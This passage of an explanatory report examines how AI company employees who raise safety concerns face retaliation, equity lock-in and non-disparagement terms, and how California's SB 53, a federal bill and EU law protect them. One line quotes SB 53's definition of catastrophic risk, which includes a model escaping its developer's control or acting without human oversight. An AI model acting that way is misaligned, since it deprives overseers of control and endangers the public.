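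Quick retaliation for her objections to how Google treated her paper and minorities best explains Gebru's departure. Google's account explains the speed, because she had offered to leave if it refused her conditions, but it explains less well why the company refused to discuss a leaving date. In Mitchell's case, discipline is at least as good an explanation as retaliation if Google was right about the files, which she had an obvious motive to collect.

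If OpenAI questioned Aschenbrenner about loyalty in the interviews, as he describes, retaliation is the better explanation for his dismissal, and the earlier warning suggests that the hostility had begun some months before. If the interviews were mostly about the document, it looks like an ordinary dismissal for a leak. It isn't possible to tell which explanation fits Beiermeister's case until the date and content of the complaint against her are known.

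## What leaving an AI company costs

An employee whose colleagues freeze them out can resign before being dismissed, if they can afford to. At AI companies, much of the cost of leaving is equity, the shares or share-like units that employees receive as part of their pay. Employees who leave may also lose the freedom to criticise the company, and safety researchers lose access to the models they wanted to make safer. The size of these losses matters for Harper's claim that mobbing is common where employees can't easily leave and employers can't easily dismiss them.

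### How equity ties an employee to a company

Suppose an AI company grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million. The shares vest, or become hers, in instalments, typically over four years. Many companies set a vesting cliff, a waiting period before the first instalment. Employees usually wait a year and then get the first 25%, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. If the researcher leaves after 11 months, she gets none of the $1 million in shares she would have received a month later.

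The value of an employee's unvested shares overstates what she loses by leaving, because she no longer has to work to earn them and her next employer would probably grant her shares too. Her loss is the difference between the two pay packages, which is largest when the first company's shares have risen sharply since the grant. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first share buyback in May 2025 and at $900 billion about a year later. If we ignore the new shares Anthropic issued in between, a $400,000 grant at the first valuation would have grown to about $6.2 million. An employee who gave up that grant could be millions of dollars worse off even if a rival matched its original value.

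Vested shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash because they don't trade on an exchange, and Wilson notes that employees may owe tax on them before they can sell any. Companies ease this problem with tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Someone who leaves between offers keeps their vested shares but may have to wait a long time to sell them, and the company usually decides who can take part in an offer.

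After a public listing, employees can sell their shares on the stock market, usually once a lock-up has ended, a period in which existing shareholders have agreed not to sell. The lock-up applies to former employees as well as current ones, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to stay in the job. It may discourage both groups from speaking out, since a public warning could lower the price of shares they can't yet sell.

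Equity might also affect how colleagues treat someone who raises concerns. If a safety researcher delays a launch shortly before a share sale, everyone on the product team could lose money. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes them more hostile.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI no longer has a vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before they receive any equity. It cut the period from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI also shortened its vesting cliff in the summer of 2025. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any equity, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Competition for staff was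 probably the main motive, but the change also helps a new safety researcher who annoys a manager in her third month. Under the old rule, the company could have dismissed her without giving her any equity.

Wilson counts at least eight OpenAI share sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each in a sale arranged with SoftBank in December 2024. In October 2025, about 600 employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to the Chinese technology site 36氪 in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The article says that around 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million, the rest averaged $8.3 million, and employees had to have held their shares for two years.

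Two researchers on the same OpenAI team may face very different costs if they leave. One who joined in 2021 may have enough money never to work again, while one who joined in 2025 may own shares worth millions on paper and have sold none. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), OpenAI was still preparing for its public offering in early December 2026 and reportedly wanted staff to focus on raising short-term revenue.

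Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found in the prospectus that, despite a lock-up, directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. An earlier version of the filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares, belonging to various holders, come out of the lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest follow in stages over the next year.

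Anyone whose shares are still locked risks a fall in the price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed two days later, that Friday, at $88.30, so a holding worth $2 million at the opening fell to about $1.6 million. The listing does make it easier to leave with vested shares, because an employee can now look up their price and plan when to sell. It helps much less when an employee's next vesting date is months away.

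The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reports that, before the listing, Anthropic was considering making all its staff sell shares through trading plans that fix sales in advance, a method normally used by top executives. An employee on such a plan couldn't sell everything the day before publishing a warning. That would limit their choice of when to sell, but help them answer a charge of insider trading. Anthropic also created a special class of shares for employees, with votes on a few matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These shares have no economic rights, so employees lose no money by giving them up.

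### Jacob Coxon's early exit

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios in *Scoop* that employees there have to stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The size of his grant is not public. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, which probably made the Anthropic equity easier to give up.

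Because Coxon gave up the shares, it is much less plausible that he was exaggerating the power of AI to enrich himself through Anthropic, though this has no bearing on whether his predictions are right. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. A newcomer who leaves before the vesting cliff is therefore unusual, or at least unusually visible, since someone who leaves after four months without a public statement attracts no attention.

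Nothing in his interview suggests that colleagues had turned on him. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Anthropic did not immediately respond to her questions, though it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

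### OpenAI's exit agreements

Coxon could leave and speak because he was willing to give up shares he had not yet earned. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing all their vested equity, the shares they already owned, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or signed it and then broke it. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for Vox, that it lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a breach.

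Many technology companies make departing employees promise to keep secrets. Threatening their vested equity is different, because they have already earned it. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called such a threat "egregious and unusual". In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave the employee seven days to either sign exit documents that required silence or risk losing millions of dollars.

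Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated how many of OpenAI's safety staff had left, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company when he resigned in 2024. By refusing, he risked losing equity that Time puts at about $2 million and that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He still couldn't reveal OpenAI's secrets, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

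Sam Altman responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and said he had not known about the threat but should have. Leaked documents then showed that he had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, Vox found language in them that gave the company very wide powers over the shares. Altman's signature means that he had a chance to know about these powers, and that they did not originate with an overzealous personnel officer. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know, which goes a little too far, since chief executives sign long legal papers without reading every clause.

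On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It dropped the non-disparagement term from the standard papers and released most people who had already agreed to it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements made the promise mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

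Quartz reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who didn't sign. If so, nobody suffered the loss that Kokotajlo was prepared to accept. But a threat can silence people who believe it, even if it is never carried out. Those who had signed couldn't even explain their silence. The lack of complaints from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very poor evidence that it had treated them well.

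Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Federal rules restrict agreements that impede reports to the SEC, but an employee who doesn't know this may obey an invalid term.

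### The demand for a "right to warn"

Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, a June 2024 open letter about confidentiality agreements. The signatories asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish critics by withholding vested equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most ambitious demand was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

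This last demand drew the most serious objection. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam accepted that whistleblowers need protection but argued publicly that the letter would let safety staff reveal a leading AI company's secrets whenever they thought it right. An employee who misjudges a risk could give away details useful to a hostile government. The letter did say that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but employees would still decide for themselves whether the other channels had failed. An independent body that could receive secrets without publishing them would address much of this objection, provided that people trusted it to act.

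Platformer and others made a weaker objection, that the signatories revealed so little. A signatory who broke a confidentiality agreement to ask for the right to break it would have confirmed Achiam's fears.

### Silence at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements, which pay departing employees in return for certain promises. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June. He added that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. He said some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could mention the terms. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his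 had explicitly forbidden it, and that Anthropic had since released him.

OpenAI's terms put more pressure on leavers than the other company's did, because OpenAI's leavers stood to lose what they already had. Someone who refuses a severance payment is no worse off than if the company had offered nothing. The effect on public knowledge may have been similar, though, since outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee of either company had no criticisms or had agreed not to make them.

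Meta did enforce such a promise, against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement term in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir accusing the company's leaders of sexual harassment and improper concessions to China. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior".

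Meta took Wynn-Williams to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Within days of the book's publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The arbitrator was enforcing the agreement and did not decide whether the book was true. The order didn't bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said she had not had to pay anything under the agreement.

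Wynn-Williams's dispute shows how long a non-disparagement promise can last, though she was not a safety researcher and the dispute isn't about AI models. An author giving interviews about a book could commit 40 breaches in a few weeks. At $50,000 each, they would come to $2 million, as much as Kokotajlo had at stake.

### The price of leaving now or later

The cost of leaving depends heavily on the exact terms. For example, a hypothetical employee holds $2 million of vested equity, and another $1 million vests in two months. If her vested equity is safe, leaving today costs her $1 million. If a clause puts the vested equity at risk as well, leaving today and refusing to sign the exit agreement could cost her $3 million.

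| | Leaves today | Leaves in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity is safe | Loses $1 million | Loses nothing |
| Vested equity is at risk and she signs | Loses $1 million and the freedom to criticise | Loses the freedom to criticise |
| Vested equity is at risk and she refuses to sign | Could lose $3 million | Could lose $3 million |

The table ignores equity that vests later and anything a new employer might offer. In the first row, she can avoid the whole cost by waiting. If colleagues are shunning her, enduring it for two months earns her almost $17,000 a day on top of her salary. In the last row, waiting doesn't help, because the company can then threaten the additional million too.

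Signing lets her keep the money, so the clause deters her from speaking much more than from leaving. The threat can work even if the company is unlikely to carry it out. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel her $2 million in vested equity, her expected loss from refusing to sign is $100,000. But she can't insure against losing the full amount, and if it is most of what her family owns, she might well sign anyway.

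An employee who would forfeit $1 million by leaving before it vests loses only $200,000 if a rival pays her an $800,000 signing bonus to start now. Staying doesn't guarantee her the million either, because an employer that can dismiss her at will could do so the day before the vesting date, unless the law or her contract forbids it. That risk might keep her silent even if no manager mentions it.

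### Whether exit is limited enough for mobbing

American AI companies can usually dismiss people easily. Leaving is harder for some employees than others, but few are as stuck as the professors Harper describes. 36氪 reports that Meta and others have offered packages of more than $100 million since 2024 to recruit AI talent. Few people get offers like that, and competitors may hesitate to hire a safety researcher whose employer has accused them of leaking. But most researchers who resign on good terms can probably find well-paid work in the same city.

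Many safety staff did leave OpenAI. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024. Some must have left while the threat to vested equity was still in force. thezvi notes that a large share of the OpenAI staff who did not sign the November 2023 letter calling for the board to resign were gone about six months later. They may have felt unwelcome or believed that their work was doing harm, but in either case they did not stay through years of hostility.

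The remaining limits are money, attachment to the mission and freedom to speak. Attachment to the mission may be the hardest for a job offer to overcome. A researcher who thinks that AI could kill everyone, and that she has some influence over how one company builds it, may feel that resigning would mean abandoning her duty. Outside evaluators do related work, but they see only what the companies show them. She might therefore put up with isolation that would lead an ordinary engineer to leave for a competitor.

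Harper's claim could mean that mobbing happens only where it is hard to dismiss someone, or that it can also happen where leaving is costly for the employee. Most of the public cases at OpenAI and Google ended abruptly, which favours the first reading. This is weak evidence, because people who stay silently for the sake of a vesting date don't appear in the news. Kokotajlo and Coxon became known because they were willing to lose the money.

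An anonymous survey could provide a better test by asking staff both about shunning and when their next large block of shares vests. Comparing people with similar jobs and length of service would help, since those with the most equity have often been there longest and have had more time to make enemies. OpenAI's changes to its vesting cliff also allow a comparison. If the cost of leaving encourages mistreatment, new recruits should have reported less of it after December 2025, although much else at the company changed in the same period.

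### Non-competes and dismissal in Britain

Google DeepMind's London staff may be closer to the conditions Harper describes. Press reports in April 2025 said that some of them had non-compete terms in their contracts that barred them from working for a rival for up to a year after leaving. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. It generally pays people during this time, so they mainly lose up to a year of access to the most advanced work. Almost all non-compete terms are unenforceable in California, so a colleague at Google's headquarters there could join a competitor immediately.

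It is also harder to dismiss someone in Britain. Employers generally need a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss anyone who has worked for them for two years, a qualifying period due to fall to six months in January 2027. A British researcher can therefore be both harder to dismiss and slower to leave than an American doing the same job for the same company, so if Harper's claim is right, there should be more mobbing in London than in California.

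No published survey makes that comparison, and the results would be hard to interpret. British managers might treat staff more carefully because employees can challenge a dismissal more easily. A researcher on a year's paid leave also has an income and time to recover, so resigning early might be easier for them than for an American with a mortgage and a vesting date.

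## Which laws cover shunning, poor reviews and dismissal

Most American employees work at will, and most US states have no law against mobbing. A safety researcher whose colleagues shun her must therefore show that the treatment was illegal for some other reason, usually because it was retaliation. If colleagues have only stopped speaking to her, harm is usually the hardest of OSHA's four elements to prove. After a dismissal the harm is obvious, and the dispute is over whether her report helped to cause it.

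### When colleagues stop talking

The usual American test of harm comes from the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Burlington Northern v. White*. Sheila White, a forklift operator at a Tennessee rail yard, complained that her supervisor had made insulting remarks about women. The railway moved her to heavier and dirtier track work, and later suspended her without pay for 37 days. Although the railway reinstated her with back pay, she won her case because such treatment might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. The Court also cited a legal textbook's observation that courts had rejected claims over snubbing by supervisors and co-workers.

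In *Brooks v. City of San Mateo* (2000), a California case, a federal appeals court did not count ostracism by co-workers as an adverse action, because an employer can't force its employees to socialise. A researcher would have a stronger claim if she could show that the shunning damaged her work, for example because colleagues withheld test results or left her out of meetings where they assigned projects. She would also need evidence that managers arranged this, or knew about it and let it continue.

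Managers can also cause shunning by exposing a whistleblower. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at Halliburton, confidentially reported questionable accounting to the SEC. The company then named him in an email to his colleagues, who began to avoid him. In 2014 an appeals court upheld a ruling that exposing him was retaliation.

British law deals with hostile colleagues more directly. Three nurses reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications, and other staff turned on them. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that their employer was not liable for what those staff did. Parliament changed the law in 2013, so an employer is now liable when its staff mistreat a whistleblower at work, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent this. Google DeepMind's London researchers can rely on that rule if they report a danger to anyone's health or safety through a channel the law recognises.

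### A poor review

The EEOC lists lowered evaluations among the acts that can count as retaliation, but a poor review with no consequences is a weak basis for a claim. The claim is much stronger if the employee lost a bonus, a promotion or a grant of shares because of the rating. California's courts require treatment that materially affects the conditions of employment, which is a little stricter than the federal test of whether the treatment would deter a complaint.

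American courts do consider a series of acts together. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a sales manager had refused to dismiss a saleswoman whom the manager's boss considered insufficiently attractive. By the manager's account, her superiors then asked her subordinates for negative information about her, criticised her in front of them and sent her critical memos. The California Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, reasoning that retaliation may consist of many small injuries. The alleged conduct closely resembles Harper's description of a leader collecting complaints, so an American employee can sometimes bring a claim over mobbing as retaliation, provided she can connect it to a protected act.

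### Dismissal and the burden of proof

In many retaliation cases, the employee first shows that she made a protected report and lost her job in circumstances that suggest the two are linked. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and she must prove that this reason is a pretext. The contributing-factor standard is easier for her, because the burden of proof moves to the employer once she shows the report played some part in the decision.

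California applies the easier standard to whistleblowers. Wallen Lawson, who managed paint sales for PPG, told the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour. His performance scores had also fallen. PPG put him on an improvement plan and then dismissed him. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that he didn't have to prove that PPG's complaints about his work were a pretext.

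In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a whistleblower does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's customers, had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon after a very good review, and said it was cutting staff. Under the Court's reasoning, an employer could be liable even if it moved a whistleblower because it sincerely believed he would be happier elsewhere. That could apply to the friendly manager in Harper's essay. In 2025, an appeals court again set aside the jury's verdict for Murray because it found that the judge had described the contributing-factor test too loosely.

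The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) creates a rebuttable presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if the employer penalises them within 90 days of certain protected acts. According to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog, this helps employees through the early stages of a case but doesn't change what counts as retaliation. An employer with a documented reason, such as the findings of a leak investigation, can still win.

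The presumption's 90-day limit suits quick dismissals better than mobbing. If a company dismisses a researcher seven months after her only report, the dismissal falls outside the period, though a formal warning in the second month would fall within it. But a researcher who makes a protected report every month is always within 90 days of her last one, so the presumption would do little to separate retaliation from ordinary discipline.

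### Which warnings about AI the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Many AI dangers aren't illegal, so the state passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The law lets some employees report a lawful danger only if it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk.

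FindLaw reproduces the definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
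- escape the control of its developer or user.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. A researcher who finds that a model could help criminals shut down hospitals could not rely on this part of the law. She would also struggle to know whether a 1% chance of disaster is "material", since the definition gives no figure.

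Only a "covered employee" can report such dangers. This is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition narrow, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI thinks the definition could cover most safety staff or only those assigned to catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

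Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, which is often the safer option. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make misleading statements about such risks. A researcher who can show that her company skipped a test it had promised doesn't need to predict 50 deaths. She may also gain the 90-day presumption. The presumption refers to Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, which contains the general whistleblower law. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows that SB 53's rules on reporting dangers are in Chapter 5.1. It is therefore uncertain whether the presumption covers reports of dangers that break no law.

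Protection depends just as much on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or private evaluators. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that would protect disclosures to outside safety organisations like those alleged in the October 2026 dismissals. Bullock did not judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees. They might still have a claim if they could show that warnings to their own superiors had contributed to the decision. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns.

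An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. SB 53 also lets a court intervene before trial, and the court must consider whether inaction would frighten other employees into silence. But the civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

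LawAI also doubted that the attorney general had the expertise to assess AI dangers, or a clear mandate to act where nobody had broken the law. The office is at least willing to confront a large developer, since it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for allegedly endangering the public, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

### Federal law and the European Union

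Federal law currently gives AI staff only indirect protection. Attaullah Baig invoked Sarbanes-Oxley against Meta. That law covers public companies, so Anthropic's employees gained its protection when the company listed its shares. To use it, they would have to link a safety problem to fraud, which Baig has so far failed to do. Lying to investors about safety tests might qualify, but releasing a dangerous model and describing it honestly would not.

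The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would be much broader. It would cover any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies is the kind of warning the bill describes, but the bill would still not protect sharing a document with outside researchers.

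The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote or "harass" a whistleblower. The ban on harassment might help a target of mobbing if managers took part. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill doesn't specify whether lost pay includes shares that would have vested, which could be worth far more than her salary.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even this bill could leave out employees who report breaches of state AI laws and evaluators whom companies contract to test models. The bill does cover independent contractors, so the gap for evaluators presumably concerns those employed by evaluation firms.

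Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no progress on the whistleblower bill since it went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the defence bill had passed the House and a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). By early December, nobody had reported that either the whistleblower bill or the amendment had become law.

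The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It explicitly forbids retaliation by dismissal, negative performance assessment or ostracism. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds for its actions. She is protected only if she reported a breach of the law, and a danger that the AI Act permits is not enough.

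| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees for dangers, any employee for breaches | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act |
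| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, some colleagues | The employer or authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not reported as enacted | In force for the AI Act |

The directive protects someone who goes public if, for example, authorities failed to act on an earlier report or there is an imminent danger to the public. Its protection depends on the national law that governs the job, so it may cover a researcher employed in Paris but probably not a colleague in San Francisco who finds the same fault.

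### Countries with laws against mobbing

In some countries, an employee can complain about mobbing without having reported anything. In 1993, Sweden adopted an ordinance on "victimisation at work", which it defined as recurrent, clearly negative acts that could place an employee outside the workplace community. This definition is very close to Leymann's account of shunning. The ordinance required employers to prevent such treatment and deal with it quickly.

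A broader regulation on working conditions replaced the ordinance in 2016 and dropped the word "recurrent" from the definition. Another regulation has applied since January 2025. Swedish employers must still make clear that they don't accept victimisation and tell staff how to report it. The national work environment authority can order an employer to improve, but the rules give the target no right to compensation. They are better suited to stopping mobbing early than to helping someone who has already lost a job.

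French law gives the target more protection. Since 2002 it has forbidden "moral harassment", meaning repeated acts whose aim or effect is to worsen working conditions in a way that may harm an employee's dignity, health or career. The acts need not continue for six months, and a single manager can commit the offence. An employee who sues must present facts that suggest harassment, and the employer must then justify its conduct on objective grounds. Courts can annul a dismissal that results from harassment, and offenders can go to prison.

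The France Télécom case extended this to company policy. Between 2006 and 2008 the company's leaders sought to cut 22,000 jobs, mostly among staff with civil-service protection from dismissal. Managers pressed people to leave through forced transfers and other measures, and a number of employees killed themselves. A court convicted the company and several executives in 2019. In January 2025 France's highest court upheld the convictions of the former chief executive and his deputy, confirming that a policy can amount to moral harassment even if the people who set it never dealt with the individual victims. The case fits Harper's claim that employers make work unbearable where they can't easily dismiss people, although the campaign targeted a whole workforce rather than one person.

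Italy has no specific law on mobbing, and its courts have developed the rules from an employer's general duties under the Civil Code. Acquadro Maran, Varetto and colleagues trace the first recognised cases to two rulings in Turin in 1999. Of the 73 later judgments they analysed, 68 involved attacks on the target's personal or professional life, such as changed duties. They included only cases that courts had accepted as mobbing, so the study doesn't measure how many claims fail. Italian courts generally look for an intention to persecute, which may be harder to prove than what a California whistleblower must show, that their whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them.

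California requires larger employers to train supervisors about "abusive conduct", but doesn't make that conduct illegal in itself. Legislators in many American states have proposed bills that would let targets sue, but almost none have passed. Puerto Rico, a US territory, passed a law against workplace harassment in 2020.

### What a contract can't forbid

SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports, according to FindLaw's text of the law. It doesn't mention former employees. The federal bill would cover both current and former employees and make any waiver of its rights unenforceable.

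California also bars employers from making staff give up the right to disclose their working conditions, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* explains. A researcher could probably tell a journalist that her colleagues had ignored her for months, since that reveals nothing about a model. The rule doesn't allow her to disclose trade secrets. The general whistleblower law likewise doesn't prevent employers from acting against employees who breach trade-secret confidentiality, but SB 53's reporting rules contain no such exception.

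The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of the law. A researcher who suspects a breach can therefore safely explain to such a person how a model works. If she only thinks the model is dangerous, she may have to describe the danger without revealing the design.

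A contract can also keep a dispute out of public view by requiring private arbitration. California tried to stop employers from making employees agree to this, but an injunction prevents the state from enforcing the ban against most arbitration agreements. The federal AI bill would let whistleblowers go to the Labor Department, and later to court, regardless of their contracts.

### Company channels and the case for secrecy

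SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. LawAI points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause for their belief to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a poorly founded worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates.

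Some companies had made promises before the law required them. In July 2024, five senators asked whether OpenAI met the standards it set for its own suppliers, which had to offer whistleblowing channels and forbid retaliation. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and a way to take reports to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop people from raising safety concerns. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, its policies or the law. Anthropic's promise is the most specific about safety. A worried AI researcher at Google would have to interpret how its general rule applied to their concern.

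The Information reports that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

A good policy has little effect if employees haven't read it or don't believe it. No large published survey shows how many employees at AI companies know about these channels or trust them. A useful survey would ask whether they could name someone they would report a danger to, and whether they expected that person to protect them. Comparing answers from before and after October 2026 would help show whether OpenAI's dismissals discouraged people at other companies too.

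The companies have a serious argument for restricting what staff say to outsiders. A rival or hostile government that learns how a model works can copy years of research, and nobody can undo the leak. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Employees who mean well can also cause harm, because a researcher may not know which details a competitor lacks, and a small safety group that receives the information may be much easier to hack than an AI company.

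AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. This is a strong argument against letting employees send secrets to anyone they trust, but a much weaker one against SB 53, which protects reports to officials and people inside the company. The federal bill also addresses theft, since it would protect employees who report poor security at their company.

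California also limits how employers search for leaks. They generally can't ask for access to an employee's personal accounts and messages, except for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI's request to see the three researchers' Signal chats may fall within that exception, depending on what it suspected and how much it looked at.

Outside evaluation is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Evaluators can't judge a model without confidential information, and companies will give them less if they expect leaks. But staff will also tell evaluators less if they might be fired for an ordinary conversation. A company could reduce both risks by writing down in advance what its technical contacts may share and who can approve exceptions.
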